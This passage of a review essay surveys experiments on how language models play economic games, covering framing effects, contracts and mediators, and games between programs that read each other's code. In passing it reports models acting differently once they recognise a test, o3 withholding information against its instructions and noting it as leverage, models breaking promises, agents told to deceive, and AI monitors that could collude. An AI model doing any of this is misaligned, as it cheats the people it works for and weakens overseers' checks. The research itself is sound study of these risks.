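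A model's average can also match the human average for different reasons. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the study the game was based on. Like the people, it almost always joined the group that allowed rewards and punishments. But the people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Someone designing an institution around the threat of punishment would learn little from the matching contributions.

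### The story around the game

Researchers usually remove the story from a game to isolate the effect of its payoffs. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, added stories to test how much they affect models' choices. They used the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken and a game in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. They set each game in five situations: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, talks between industry leaders on environmental rules, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a conversation between two friends seeking a compromise. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played each of the 20 combinations 300 times.

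When the players were friends, GPT-4 always cooperated in all four games. In the other situations, it mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and the harmless game, and mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Changing the players from chief executives to friends could therefore reverse its choice even when the payoffs stayed the same. GPT-4's explanations of its choices between friends emphasized the long-term relationship, although the prompt gave no reason to expect one. Lorè and Heydari were uneasy about its frequent defection in Chicken, which theorists have used to model nuclear brinkmanship.

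Lorè and Heydari calculated how much knowing each story or game helped to predict a model's choices. For Llama 2, the friends story scored 0.091 and the most influential game 0.088, so the story mattered about as much as the payoffs. For GPT-4, the figures were 0.161 and 0.186, and the other stories mattered far less. For GPT-3.5, all five stories outranked all four games, which Lorè and Heydari take as a sign that it was especially sensitive to context. However, its highest score was only 0.016, so neither story nor payoffs predicted its choices well, and it often defected even in the game where defecting could only reduce its points.

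Newer models still respond to framing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the payoffs raised the share of equilibrium choices in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that gave the best total outcome by 10.6 points. When the researchers removed the scenario and left only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the vast majority of models defected. Studies that use only payoffs, as many of the cheapest do, may therefore make models look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting.

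The wording of a game can affect how models play even when the prompt states the payoffs. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares standard, moral and risk-based descriptions of one prisoner's dilemma. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives a similar pair of prompts, one of which replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. Greater reasoning ability has evidently not removed this sensitivity to wording. In *SODE* (2026), the reasoning models often worked out the payoff of a single round and defected, even though the game continued. Framing the game around the long run kept a reasoning model's cooperation high with a generous opponent, but hardly changed the behavior of a model trained only to follow instructions.

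### How long the findings lasted

Claims about how language models play have quickly become outdated. Akata and colleagues posted their preprint in 2023, and by the time the journal version appeared in 2025, Li and Shirado were already testing o1. In a single paper, Fontana and colleagues found Llama 2 forgiving and its successor unforgiving. The finding that ordinary models cooperate while reasoning models act selfishly held for little more than a year before Tewolde and colleagues found ordinary models that also defected. DeepSeek-V3 had been an exception from the start. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the models Tewolde and colleagues tested.

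Findings about older models are still repeated after those models are no longer in use. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls language models "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma, based on studies of earlier models. It also repeats Lorè and Heydari's ranking of Llama 2 above GPT-4 in abstract strategic reasoning. A reader choosing a research topic or a model for a negotiation could easily mistake these for findings about current systems.

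Findings from experiments that changed one thing and kept the model the same have held up better. Lorè and Heydari showed in 2023 that the story around a game can change a model's choice, and researchers were still finding such effects in 2026. The warnings about the order of options and about long histories apply to experiments with any model. These studies also showed that a company deploying an agent cannot assume it will cooperate because an earlier model did, or because the same model did under another prompt. Li and Shirado's mixed groups showed how a few free-riders can lower the cooperation of the rest, which no test of a single model would have revealed.

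A measurement of one model's cooperation rate loses most of its value when people stop using the model, so a researcher who produces only such measurements adds little that lasts. This weakens the case for cheap experiments. But anyone who needs to know how current models behave has to measure them again after each release, which favors experiments that are cheap and quick to run, because one that took two years to build would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

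### Near-identical designs

Every new model also gives researchers a reason to run an old experiment again. By 2024, Fontana and colleagues could name ten earlier studies of language models in economic games when they listed the shortcomings of such work. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the format of Akata and colleagues, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the history in the prompt. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another repeated version, with payoffs in years of prison. These examples show that researchers keep returning to the design, but measuring its share of the field's work would require counting papers on other problems as well.

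Before Gao and Raffo's study, Fontana and colleagues had used two open models, 100 rounds and a memory of the last ten, and had compared their results with published findings on people. Gao and Raffo nevertheless justify their study by saying that earlier ones lacked open models, a memory of past rounds or a direct comparison with data from people. They added smaller models, human data from a matching game, and the version with changing partners. That version produced their most interesting result, and they created it by altering one paragraph of the prompt.

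Repeating experiments is valuable in this field because many results rest on a few runs and one wording of the prompt. But a repeat can show that models have changed only if it keeps the prompt, the opponents and the number of rounds the same, and most of these studies changed several of those at once. Fontana and colleagues found more forgiveness than Akata and colleagues had, but they used different models, random opponents and games ten times as long, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Tewolde and colleagues made a partial comparison possible by including GPT-4o among much newer models. Adding an old model costs a few dollars, and it let readers see that the same system cooperates under one set of instructions and free-rides under another.

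## Whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour elsewhere

A cooperation rate is useful to a company deploying an agent only if it has external validity, meaning that it holds outside the experiment. Cecilia Tilli, an associate director for research and grants at the Cooperative AI Foundation, doubts that results from the classic games do. In the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025), she argues that another round of the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help, because toy experiments with current models can't give robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings. The Foundation's 2026 funding call excludes toy systems. Tilli does not claim that these experiments took people or money from other work, but if the evidence is as weak as she argues, that would be a reason to run fewer of them even if they took nothing.

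### Four objections to the games

Classic games leave out most of what an agent deals with in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the models in these studies have usually been prompted only with a script and given no tools. Tilli thinks this makes the results hard to generalise. Better models do not remove this objection, since it concerns the scenarios. Richer scenarios make failures harder to interpret, because an agent that fails to reach a deal in a long negotiation may have been unwilling to cooperate or may have lost track of the terms.

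Tilli also objects that framing heavily influences how models play, and newer experiments support her. According to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), cooperation changes with the size of the payoffs, although multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the game unchanged. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve openly available models on a single consumer graphics card. Changing only the presentation of a game shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons, and some of these shifts were very large. For example, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changing the content of the prompt, such as by giving the model a selfish persona, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. That is less worrying,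 because an agent ought to respond to the content of its instructions.

Models were probably also trained on text about these games. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that researchers cannot distinguish apparently spontaneous group behaviour from the repetition of published experiments. Bin Tareaf tested for such repetition by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, though people tend to refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting and so should have refused anything less. Only one of the twelve models used 40 as its cutoff, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 that was also the only one trained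 to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to people's cutoff in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40. Reasoning may therefore help models follow unfamiliar payoffs, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

Neutral labels such as J and F may not hide a game from a model. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim from the rules alone. Heavier disguises, such as a story, sharply reduced recognition, but most models played about as well as before. So a model that recognises a game may not be relying on memory to play it.

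Newer models weaken Tilli's objection that models are not strategic enough for their cooperation to mean much, but part of it still stands. She worried that a model might cooperate because it was bad at pursuing its own goal, and that researchers would mistake this for safe behaviour. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did pursue the goal they were given, by defecting. But this took little strategy, because defecting is the dominant action in a one-shot dilemma. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the best choice depended on the other players. The models played a collective-risk game, where a group must contribute enough between them to avoid a loss, with scripted partners who made every contribution a waste of money. No model made the most profitable choice, which was to contribute nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome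 was settled.

Tilli's last objection is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. She cites several studies in which models behaved differently once they recognised a test, and considers the risk greatest in scenarios unlike current everyday use. A payoff table is an obvious example. Evaluation awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model that spots a test might cooperate to look good, or it might treat the game as a textbook exercise and give the standard answer, which is to defect. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so this objection may become stronger with time.

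### Measuring one property at a time

Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties that make up cooperative behaviour instead of scoring cooperation as a whole. Some studies would test how a property affects interactions. Her example is an experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, in which agents sharing a resource used it more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Other studies would measure how strongly an agent has a property, as Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues did with a set of questions about decision theory.

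Her list of properties came from a 2025 workshop. It covers motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, norms, and strategy. The questions include whether an agent values others doing badly, keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, uses threats, helps to set up institutions, or is easy to exploit. Several of these are directly relevant to the problems set out in 2020. A researcher who followed the proposal could still use cheap tests, but would use more of them to study commitment and coercion.

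A researcher can test one property in many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend on a single scenario. Some of those tasks can look like ordinary work, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. Tilli distinguishes what an agent can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capability Is Not Propensity* applies this distinction to seven models helping with civic discussions. Subtle pressure to leave things out lowered the models' scores for preserving dissenting views by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. The pilot had only ten scenarios, but it shows how a test under friendly instructions can miss a change that appears under pressure.

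Tilli would reserve simulated games for testing hypotheses. For example, researchers could measure how well several agents judge whom to trust, predict which groups will cooperate, and test the prediction in a simulated dilemma. A wrong prediction would suggest that they had missed or misdefined a relevant property. Tilli lists this possibility as a major uncertainty in her approach. She also expects the propensities of current models to reveal little about future agents, because those propensities mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless.

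Her approach relies on separate measurements to predict what an agent does when its motives conflict. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that a standard set of such measurements often failed to do so. They gave models 24 personas with different priorities, put them through 15 established tests of preference, and then had them play three social dilemmas. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each persona gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how often each persona looked only one round ahead, repeated its last move or chose at random, so that they would not count a mistake as generosity.

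The preferences that Abels and colleagues estimated from the separate tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma partly predicted choices in the others. An altruism questionnaire may therefore not reliably predict how an agent will treat its partners. The results also suggest that preferences estimated from games carry over to some extent, although here only to other games.

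### Games as a forecast of teamwork

If games predicted how well agents work together, their low cost would be a strong argument for running them. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran the most direct test of whether games predict behaviour outside them, in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models each play six games, usually in two groups of five, and analysed 89,475 simulations of the games.

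In the weakest-link game, players choose how much effort to pay for, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. In the shared-pool game, players take tokens from a pool, and the tokens they leave triple in value and return to everyone in equal shares. A second version of the shared-pool game lets players pay to fine others in their group. In the collective-risk game, players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50 per cent chance of losing their savings. In the O-ring game, players draw on a shared pool to do their part of a job, and one player who does nothing ruins the team's output. The sixth game is a public goods game.

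The same models then worked in teams on four scientific projects, such as finding faults in sensor data. One team prepared the data, another built a statistical model, a third evaluated it and a fourth wrote the report, all spending from a shared budget of between 50 cents and $10. The researchers had created the datasets, so they knew the right answers. They ran the projects 17,388 times in total and had a language model score the reports.

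Kumar and colleagues estimated how each report score varied with behaviour in each game, holding behaviour in the other games constant. They also controlled for the model's size, whether it was a reasoning model, and its results on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. Scores range from 0 to 1. The table shows how much a score changed when the behaviour increased by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between models.

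| Behaviour in the game | Best for the group | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | 10 | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Shared pool: tokens taken | 0 | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Shared pool with fines: tokens taken | 0 | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk: contribution per round | about 1 | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring: tokens withdrawn to work | 6 | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
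| Public goods: contribution to own group | 10 | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Every estimate except the 0.043 is distinguishable from zero by the paper's own statistics. Behaviour in the games therefore seems to give information about teamwork that the ability tests do not. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct and measurable property of a model.

But models that cooperated more in the games did not consistently make better teams. Four of the games have an obvious cooperative direction: more effort in the weakest-link game, less taken from either shared pool, and more given in the public goods game. More cooperative play went with higher accuracy in two of these games and lower accuracy in the other two. The split for quality was also two and two. More cooperative play went with lower completeness in three of the games and had no clear link to it in the fourth.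 Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

The O-ring result is the most consistent, since larger withdrawals go with worse reports on all three scores. Kumar and colleagues read this as a penalty for using up shared resources. In this game, however, players withdraw tokens to contribute to the work. If everyone withdraws 6, the job succeeds with the fewest tokens. A player who withdraws 2 contributes too little, and one who withdraws 10 wastes resources. The result therefore supports a link between cooperation and better reports only if the models differed mainly in how far they went above 6.

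The sizes of the estimates also need careful interpretation. An increase of 0.019 in accuracy is about two percentage points. The largest figures, 0.651 and −0.520, belong to two versions of nearly the same game, and a model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other. A regression cannot reliably separate the effects of two measures that move together. For a model one standard deviation higher in both, the effects would mostly cancel out, leaving a net effect of 0.131. In a check that kept the reports from influencing the game measures, the two figures shrank to 0.418 and −0.261.

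Uncertainty is probably much greater than the paper reports. The analysis has 3,473 observations but only 41 models, and each model's behaviour in the games is the same across all its observations. The equation has no term for unmeasured reasons why a model might be better or worse at the projects, so it treats about 85 observations of the same model as separate evidence about the games. It also uses eleven characteristics, six from games and five from ability and design, to explain differences among 41 models. A stronger test would estimate the equation on some of the models and predict the reports of the rest.

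The link is also a correlation, and Kumar and colleagues claim only a "predictive association". One of their results suggests that changing how a model plays games may not change how it performs on other tasks. Prompting models to consider what other players were thinking moved play slightly closer to the group's best outcome. The same kind of prompt had no clear effect on the accuracy or quality of reports, and raised completeness by only 0.023. Because the effect in the games was small, this is weak evidence against a causal link.

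The evidence is also limited because the agents in the scientific teams all had the same goal. They shared a budget, but no agent could gain at another's expense. The 2020 agendas are mainly about agents that serve different principals, but success in a team with one goal doesn't show whether an agent will exploit a rival's agent or keep a bargain with it. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). Kumar and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, partly so that the judging model would never score its own work. Unlike Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, they did not find that reasoning models cooperated less, which is another reason not to assume that results carry over between sets of models.

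Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that the games are typically 67 times faster than the scientific projects and use 38 times fewer tokens. In their results section, however, they report that playing all six games once takes 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 minutes for one project, which is only seven times faster. They recommend about 20 simulations for a reliable estimate, so profiling a model would take half an hour, or as long as three projects. The games would still save a lot of time if ranking models directly took dozens of projects per model. But a company choosing between two models could run a few of its own tasks in that half hour and see how each performs.

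### Unable or unwilling to help

A team can do badly because its members won't help each other or because they are bad at the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tried to separate these two causes. In the experiment, ten agents, all copies of the same model, work for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. A public directory shows who has each piece. Agents can ask for a piece, send a copy of one, or submit a finished task, all for free, and they are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

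Sending information does not affect the sender's own revenue, so the sender has no selfish reason to refuse, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by asking for everything it needs, sending whatever others request and submitting immediately.

Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. A low score suggests unwillingness when the system makes all the requests, because the agents still decide whether to send information. It suggests incompetence when the system answers all the requests, since the agents only have to ask and submit. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

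| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

The last two columns suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking and submitting, whereas GPT-5-mini could do the work but held information back. The first column alone would make Flash look like the less cooperative of the two. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It scored 94.9 per cent when the system answered requests, but about 15 per cent when the agents chose whether to share. In 39 per cent of its private notes, it wrote of withholding information or using it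 as leverage, although it had nothing to gain by bargaining. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it.

However, the method does not cleanly separate the two causes. When requests were automated, which should have made the task easier, o3-mini's result fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 38.6 to 18.6 per cent. In the ordinary version, o3-mini had answered 94.6 per cent of requests, which suggests it was willing to help. Automation may have given the agents too many requests to handle, or made them less inclined to help because they no longer had to ask for anything themselves.

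One attempted fix, a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared, almost tripled o3's output. This fits the idea that o3 had been unwilling to cooperate. But its output also rose by 83 per cent when the prompt spelled out what to do, including sending information to anyone who asked, so part of its failure may have come from how it understood the instruction to cooperate.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between general ability and tasks completed, but eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong link in either direction. Their experiment is also a stylised game without the pressures of real work. Unlike a single cooperation rate, though, it gives some indication of why a group failed.

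DeepSeek-R1 allows a rough comparison with the classic games. It never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma or public goods game, but when Yadav and colleagues automated requests, it shared enough for its groups to reach 70.5 per cent. The two results are compatible, because defecting raised R1's own score in the classic games, whereas withholding did not raise it in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. An agent that puts its own score first, but follows instructions when doing so doesn't lower that score, would behave both ways. Anyone who had seen only the classic games would have expected R1 to share much less than it did.

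## Language-model experiments on commitment, mechanism design and conflict

The best evidence against the drift claim is that researchers have also used cheap language-model game experiments to study the problems posed in 2020. Experiments on contracts between language models began almost as early as those on plain games. Tewolde and colleagues cite one from 2023, the year Akata and colleagues posted their preprint, and another from 2024. Their own benchmark, CoopEval, is a much larger study of the same kind. However, they believe they were the first to test mediators with language models, although describing a mediator takes only a few lines of a prompt. Researchers had apparently left this easy experiment on commitment undone for three years while they kept repeating the prisoner's dilemma.

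### Four dilemmas and four ways to change them

CoopEval combines four social dilemmas with four kinds of mechanism that might make cooperation worthwhile. The dilemmas include the prisoner's dilemma with Anna and Ben's payoffs and a public goods game in which three players contribute to a pot that grows by half.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but either could then get 6 by switching to 4. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both name 2.

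In the trust game, an investor who has already given a partner $1 decides whether to hand over another $4. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to split the proceeds. If the investor hands over the $4 and the partner splits, each gets $10. If the partner keeps everything instead, the partner gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. Both decide at the same time.

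The mechanisms leave the original actions available and add no points to the total. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of playing together again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round and each player sees the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players can hand their move to a mediator, whose public plan depends on how many players delegate. A contract sets payments between the players for particular actions and takes effect only if everyone signs.

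The models design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposes one, and then all the players vote for as many proposals as they like. The program picks a winner from the proposals with the most votes.

### How a contract changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Anna and Ben sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays the cooperator 1.5. Their payoffs become:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
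|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Anna defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is now the dominant action for both players, so both cooperate and nobody pays anything. Any payment above 1 would work, because defecting in the original game gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does. CoopEval's contracts use whole numbers of points, so their smallest effective payment is 2.

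A mediator can get the same result without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Anna gets 2 by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting herself, because the mediator then defects for Ben. If Ben doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Anna, so she gets the same as if she had defected herself. Delegating is therefore never worse for her than defecting. The mediator in effect makes the conditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues described, to cooperate if and only if the other player does.

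Theorem 1 in Tewolde and colleagues' paper generalises these examples to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. In such a game, players can reach the better outcome's payoffs in equilibrium if they have mediation or contracts. Repetition or the fuller version of reputation also works if another round is likely enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that no player would want to change plans at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

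In the proof, everyone follows the better outcome and returns to the old equilibrium if anybody deviates. In Anna and Ben's game, a player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is *δ*, the expected number of later rounds is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *δ* is at least 0.5. CoopEval uses a *δ* of 0.8.

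The theorem guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium too, so the theorem cannot predict which outcome language models will reach.

### What the six models did

The players were the same six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested without a mechanism. Every combination of models played every game three times, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners have to change. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. At the prices and token counts assumed earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, that many calls would cost about $2,200, roughly twice as much as the full design of Akata and colleagues. A small research group could therefore afford to study commitment on this scale.

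Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table gives their averages, along with scores for each game calculated from its payoff table.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
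| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts have the best average, but most of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, mediation and repetition both did better than contracts. A researcher who had tested only the familiar prisoner's dilemma would have found all three about equally good and missed these differences.

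The trust scores measure how often investors took the risk, but not how often partners repaid them. If the investor hands over the money and the partner keeps it, the two get 0 and 20, which averages 10, the same as when both cooperate.

Reputation did badly, and it did worse when players had more information. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler version of reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent. The payoff should have risen, because a good record is worth more to a player who expects more rounds. The models were evidently not responding to the incentive that makes reputation work in theory.

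In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a September 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well because they state the new incentives outright, whereas players in a reputation system have to interpret a partner's record. He also cautions that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism. His reputation systems gave players no shared standard for judging a record, and a version with one might do better.

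The models were fairly good at writing contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent of their proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and sometimes better. In the public goods game, the figure was 94 per cent. Since the players vote on the proposals, one good proposal is often enough. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' reasons. The most common were self-interest and equilibrium play, so the models did not need to care about each other to cooperate.

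A contract can raise the players' total payoff and still leave one of its signatories worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, players earned 1.44 points on average, close to the 1.5 they would get if everyone contributed. But Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Payments under the contracts probably explain most of this gap. Claude's result varied widely, so a few bad contracts may be responsible for its low average.

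The last column of the table shows what might happen if users switched to the models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. At each step, the program multiplies each model's share by *e*<sup>0.1*u*</sup>, where *u* is the model's payoff against the current mix, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If one model earns a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5 per cent per step.

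Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the score fell almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removed models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became nearly universal. This suggests that cooperation need not disappear when users choose models for their earnings. But the models never changed during selection, and no new model could enter to exploit the survivors. Tewolde lists performance against deceptive or exploitative agents as an open question.

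### Who enforces the contract

CoopEval's prompts show that the program running the experiment enforces the contracts by making the payments itself once everyone has signed. If a player delegates, the mediator's published plan determines that player's move. So players can't sign and then refuse to pay, and a mediator can't secretly favour one side.

The results therefore show that language models can design, choose and use commitment devices that someone else enforces, but not how agents working for rival principals could obtain such devices, which is the harder part of the problem set out in 2020.

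This may not matter much for some uses. Tewolde has in mind a platform where agents from different companies trade services and the operator controls the rules but not the agents' goals. An operator that held deposits from both sides could enforce a payment much as CoopEval's program does. But two governments in a dispute have no such operator, and neither do companies that distrust the only one available.

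Even where someone could enforce an agreement, there are practical obstacles. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that legal contracts cannot cover every situation and cost money to enforce, that reputation requires accurate monitoring, and that mediators may have interests of their own. Someone also has to establish which agent broke an agreement and who is responsible for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* calls for standardised agent IDs and model registries, which suggests that much of this groundwork is still to be done.

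The worked contract depends heavily on enforcement. If the defector has to pay the 1.5 only with probability *p*, the expected payment is 1.5*p*. This must exceed 1 for cooperating to be dominant, so *p* must be above two-thirds. With a payment of 4, *p* would only need to be above one-quarter, if the defector had 4 to pay. Researchers could test whether models understand this by varying *p* in the prompt, or by making payment a separate decision after the game. Either version would cost little more than the original experiment, so the price of tokens cannot explain why CoopEval assumes perfect enforcement.

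At *p* = 0 the contract is only a promise. Tewolde and colleagues left out non-binding promises because defecting remains dominant whatever the players say beforehand. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest.

CoopEval also leaves out commitments that a player makes alone. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided commitments to pay would not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so they required every player to sign a contract. Because any player can reject a contract, a threatener cannot impose one on its target. This makes sense for a study of cooperation, but CoopEval therefore cannot test the commitment races and threats that worried Clifton.

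### Programs that read each other's code

The 2020 agendas also discussed commitment through program games, which until recently were studied almost entirely in theory. Language models can now write the programs, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) could study these games experimentally in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

To test whether models understand such programs, the researchers first took 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 84 per cent of the strategies, even after every name in the code had been replaced with a meaningless string, while guessing would get about half right. But the people who wrote these strategies had no reason to mislead readers, and a program written to look cooperative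 might fool models more often.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of an open model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. Each agent wrote ten programs in turn, and after the first, it could see the opponent's previous program and the results before writing the next. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

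The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. This was sensible because each program played its opponent for ten rounds and could reward cooperation without reading code. For the same reason, the experiment gives little evidence about whether models can use code to cooperate when they have no other way to do so. A single round would have tested this better and cost less to run.

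Visible code did not reliably favour honest agents when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three kinds of agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents could persist, and so could a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

This experiment also assumes perfect enforcement, since each program sees its opponent's exact code and the simulator runs only that code. In Clifton's example of two robots pressing buttons, the equivalent assumption is that a robot's finger always follows its program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that perfect transparency may overstate what agents would know outside an experiment. *Conditional Recall* adds that someone could change the code after the other side had inspected it.

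Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call access to an opponent's exact program a "strong descriptive assumption". In practice, an agent may question another system without seeing how it works, or may know only which company made it. In their version of the game, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which can be exact, vague or empty. The more the programs could learn about each other in the prisoner's dilemma, the more cooperation they could sustain. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as both a benefit and a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another could use the same knowledge to collude against the people relying on them.

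*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. A model can interpret code that no proof system could handle, but it may misinterpret the code, so it cannot give the guarantee of a formal proof.

A similarity score is another kind of partial information. An agent that believes its opponent makes decisions in a similar way may expect that opponent to cooperate if it does. In the follow-up work that Tewolde describes, models generally cooperated more when told that they were more similar to their opponent. But it made little difference whether the score came from relevant tests or was random, and models tended to overestimate their similarity to others. Anyone who could forge the score could therefore induce a model to cooperate and then exploit it. The random scores took almost no effort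 to add, and without them the models would have appeared to be cooperating because of real similarity.

### Rules for players with secrets

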